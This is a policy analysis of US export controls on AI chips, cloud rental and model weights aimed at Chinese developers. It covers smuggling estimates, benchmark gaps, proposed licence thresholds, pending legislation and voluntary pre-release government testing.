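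Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot introduced in July, shows how much the measures can differ. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of website coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that it reached, on average, only step 17 of the simulated network attack. It completed the attack once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. In the browser test, it gained full control in none of the 41 cases.

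For a control that aims to limit military use, the hacking results matter more than users' preferences. Those results suggest that Chinese developers are behind, but by months rather than years. That would still be true if the gap widened to the nine months suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a November news analysis (Ahmed, 2026).

### How many chips get through

Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. It forecasts that Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours strict chip controls, attributes China's low output to US and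 allied limits on chipmaking equipment.

Smuggling and rental have made the chip controls less effective. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached this figure in two ways:

- It added up the cases in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all, and adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave about 530,000.
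- It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, and added chips that buyers had brought in without a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

Epoch then combined the two, but the result rests on thin evidence. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the chips in the first count, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a figure it based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

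Trade records provide a partial check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, also covers rented chips:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Likely range | Share of total |
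|---|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

If these figures are roughly right, Chinese companies got about half of their computing power by renting or smuggling chips. ChinaTalk calls the rental figure the most uncertain, because cloud companies do not reveal how much they rent to Chinese customers. It also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to distant sites. That doubt seems misplaced, since a developer can send its data once and train within a single data centre. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their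 latest language models in Southeast Asia.

Tan also reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Tencent's rental is 45 times the threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule, and INF Tech's is about seven times the threshold if its chips were also B200s. Tan considers 2,300 chips far too few to train a new frontier model, but they would have about two and a half times the computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

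The November rule targets the largest source in ChinaTalk's estimate. Nobody can yet measure its effect, because existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences.

### What restricted developers achieved

Chinese developers have built capable models with limited computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. It scores about the same on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which the US company xAI had released six months earlier. Grok 4 used perhaps 5 × 10^26 operations, or 86 times as many, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. Developers that follow others can also save effort by learning from their papers and by distillation, which uses their models' answers. The comparison still suggests that a good team can reach last year's frontier despite a shortage of chips.

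*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3, which came out in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is well above the 2 trillion at which China's ministries now propose to restrict exports. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable US model on five of seven tests.

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the controls. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after BIS had introduced them, so it doesn't cover any period without them. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips has been the primary constraint on China's progress. But China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch. Low revenue would limit their computing power even if they could buy any chip.

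The controls were meant to limit Chinese AI, but they may also have encouraged the kind of release that US export law does not restrict. DW (2026) reports that Chinese companies, faced with US limits on chips, prioritized open models built on "good enough" technology.

Controls on models might not work even if chip controls do, because a rival can copy a file or learn a method from a departing employee more easily than it can copy a chip factory. American developers already keep their best weights secret, and stealing them is a crime, so a licence requirement would mainly prevent developers from selling their weights or sharing them carelessly. There is little evidence that leading developers do either. A control on access would withhold more, since many foreign customers use these models, but most of those customers are not military rivals.

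### The case for leaving research and publication free

Supporters of wide exclusions argue that outsiders can test and improve published models without a developer's permission. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 on chips it had rented, and could check its setup by repeating one of the developer's results. But when CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 in July, before the planned release of its weights, they could run only a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

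Open weights let academics study how a model works internally, or train it further to see whether its safeguards last. Few universities could afford to train such a model themselves. If researchers needed a licence to share their findings with foreign colleagues, much of this work would slow down, including work on making models safer.

The reply is that publishing research, including safety research, also spreads training methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly to make them safer. Developers around the world, including in China, now use versions of this method to make chatbots more useful. An export official who wanted to exempt safety research would find it hard to distinguish methods that make a model obey its developer from those that make it a better product.

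Although publishing AI research can help foreign competitors, American developers also benefit from papers published abroad. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a paper describing how it had trained its R1 model to reason, and American developers could read it. A US control on publication would only stop research from leaving the United States. It would also face objections under the First Amendment.

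Another argument is that controlling public knowledge is futile. This is clearly true of a model that anyone can already download, but it is a weaker defence of a first release, because a model more capable than any open one gives its recipients something new. On Epoch's figures, though, an open model of similar ability appears about four months later on average. If officials took four months to refuse a licence, the refusal would therefore withhold very little.

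### Foreign-born researchers

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that, among the top fifth of researchers working at US institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and the rest in other countries.

These shares are several years old, and they overstate how many people the deemed export rule would affect, since many of the researchers have become permanent residents or citizens. Student figures come closer to the legal category. People on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, according to the National Science Foundation's survey of new graduates, and nearly all of them are foreign persons under the EAR while they study and when they take their first job. No public figure shows what share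 of staff at the leading AI companies still hold temporary visas.

Rozenshtein argues that a control on weights would make it very difficult for American developers to attract foreign talent, which would threaten the US lead in AI. Those who want stricter rules can answer that the same researchers may take what they know to a competitor in Beijing. A licence requirement would not prevent this very well, because it restricts only what researchers learn later, and it might even encourage them to leave. China also trains many of its own researchers. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

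### A published threshold in place of letters

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could replace private letters with a published entry in the temporary 0Y521 series once it has worked out which technical features make a model worrying. Every developer would then know what concerns the government. Kessler, the head of BIS, also wants objective standards, though he has not endorsed this proposal.

It is hard to choose what the threshold should measure. Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger. A test of hacking ability would fit the concern better, but the result could depend on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was either two or eight months behind the frontier, depending on who chose them. BIS would also have to keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to answer them. A company might then be unable to tell in advance whether its model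 was above the threshold.

A threshold would not cover published weights unless BIS also changed the definition of "published". It would not settle whether giving a customer access to a model is an export, and BIS could still send letters about models below the threshold.

### Exemptions for foreign staff and safety testers

An exemption for developers' foreign staff has the best precedent of these proposals, since both the AI Diffusion Rule and Lutnick's letter of 26 June contained one. A permanent rule would be better than an exemption granted after the fact, because it would let a developer's foreign engineers keep working on a model that the government wants fixed.

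An exemption for permanent employees, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would not help outside testers or foreign customers. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with a similar order.

Safety testers need a different protection. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbor" in which developers would agree not to sue people who test AI models in good faith or close their accounts. Several hundred academics and others signed a letter in support. But a developer cannot waive an export licence requirement, so the proposal would not have helped a foreign institute that wanted to test Fable 5 in June.

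BIS could write an export rule that lets testers share dangerous results with the developer and with government testing bodies in allied countries. The exemption in entry 4E001 for reporting software flaws is a possible model, because it depends on why people exchange information rather than on where they work. BIS would still have to decide who counts as a tester, since a hostile intelligence service could also describe its work as testing. Academics who want to publish dangerous results, rather than report them privately, would gain little from such a rule, because the controls already allow publication.

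### New legislation on access

The Remote Access Security Act has support from both parties. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls, and the House committee on competition with China shares his concern. Their main argument, Tan explains, is that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip but allow the same customer to use it over a network. The bill would also extend the controls to data centres inside the United States, which Chinese companies might turn to if they lost access to chips in Malaysia.

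Industry groups and some foreign governments oppose the bill. Tan sets out several costs:

- BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on hardware, so cloud companies would have to do most of the checking.
- Customers could hide behind shell companies or spread their work across several providers.
- Data centres abroad might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although Chinese makers currently have few to export.
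- China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths after BIS extended controls to subsidiaries of listed companies.
- US intelligence agencies might lose a way to observe what Chinese developers are doing, since the law lets them collect data on foreigners from American cloud providers.

The loss of intelligence is hard to assess from public information. Tan recommends starting with known Entity List companies and reviewing licence applications only for clusters large enough to train a frontier model. BIS set its November threshold far lower, at about a fortieth of what training such a model would need. Tan's approach would burden fewer providers, but would still let Chinese companies rent enough chips to run models for many users.

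The bill gives BIS power without specifying how to use it. If a model counts as an item subject to the EAR, the new power might cover access to models as well as chips, and a letter like the one to Anthropic would have a firmer legal basis. Rozenshtein wants Congress to go further and set standards and a process for restricting frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal days before his company received the letter. He would let the government block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. His proposal would apply to Americans as well as foreigners, so it would be a safety law rather than an export control. Neither proposal would restrict a model that a Chinese company publishes in China.

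### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly to look for hacking abilities and other national security risks. The order states that it creates no compulsory licensing. HSF Kramer noted in late June that the government had not yet published the procedures, or the criteria for deciding which models the order covers.

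OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that month is one example of cooperation. The company previewed the model to the government and then, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Foreign customers outside the group had to wait, although no export licence requirement applied to them.

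Voluntary testing is quick and does not depend on whether access to a model counts as an export. It also lets officials raise a problem before millions of people rely on the product. But it gives a developer little assurance that the government won't act after release. Anthropic showed the government Fable 5 before release and still received the letter three days after launch. HSF Kramer warns foreign businesses that they may suddenly lose access to American models they depend on.

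The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, deals more with how developers run their operations. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company protects its weights from theft, and that check might do more than a licence requirement to keep the weights from a foreign military.

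A voluntary accord cannot change which transfers need a licence, though, or stop BIS from sending another letter. It also does not bind companies that have not signed, including Chinese developers of open models. American controls can do very little to withhold capabilities that those models already provide.
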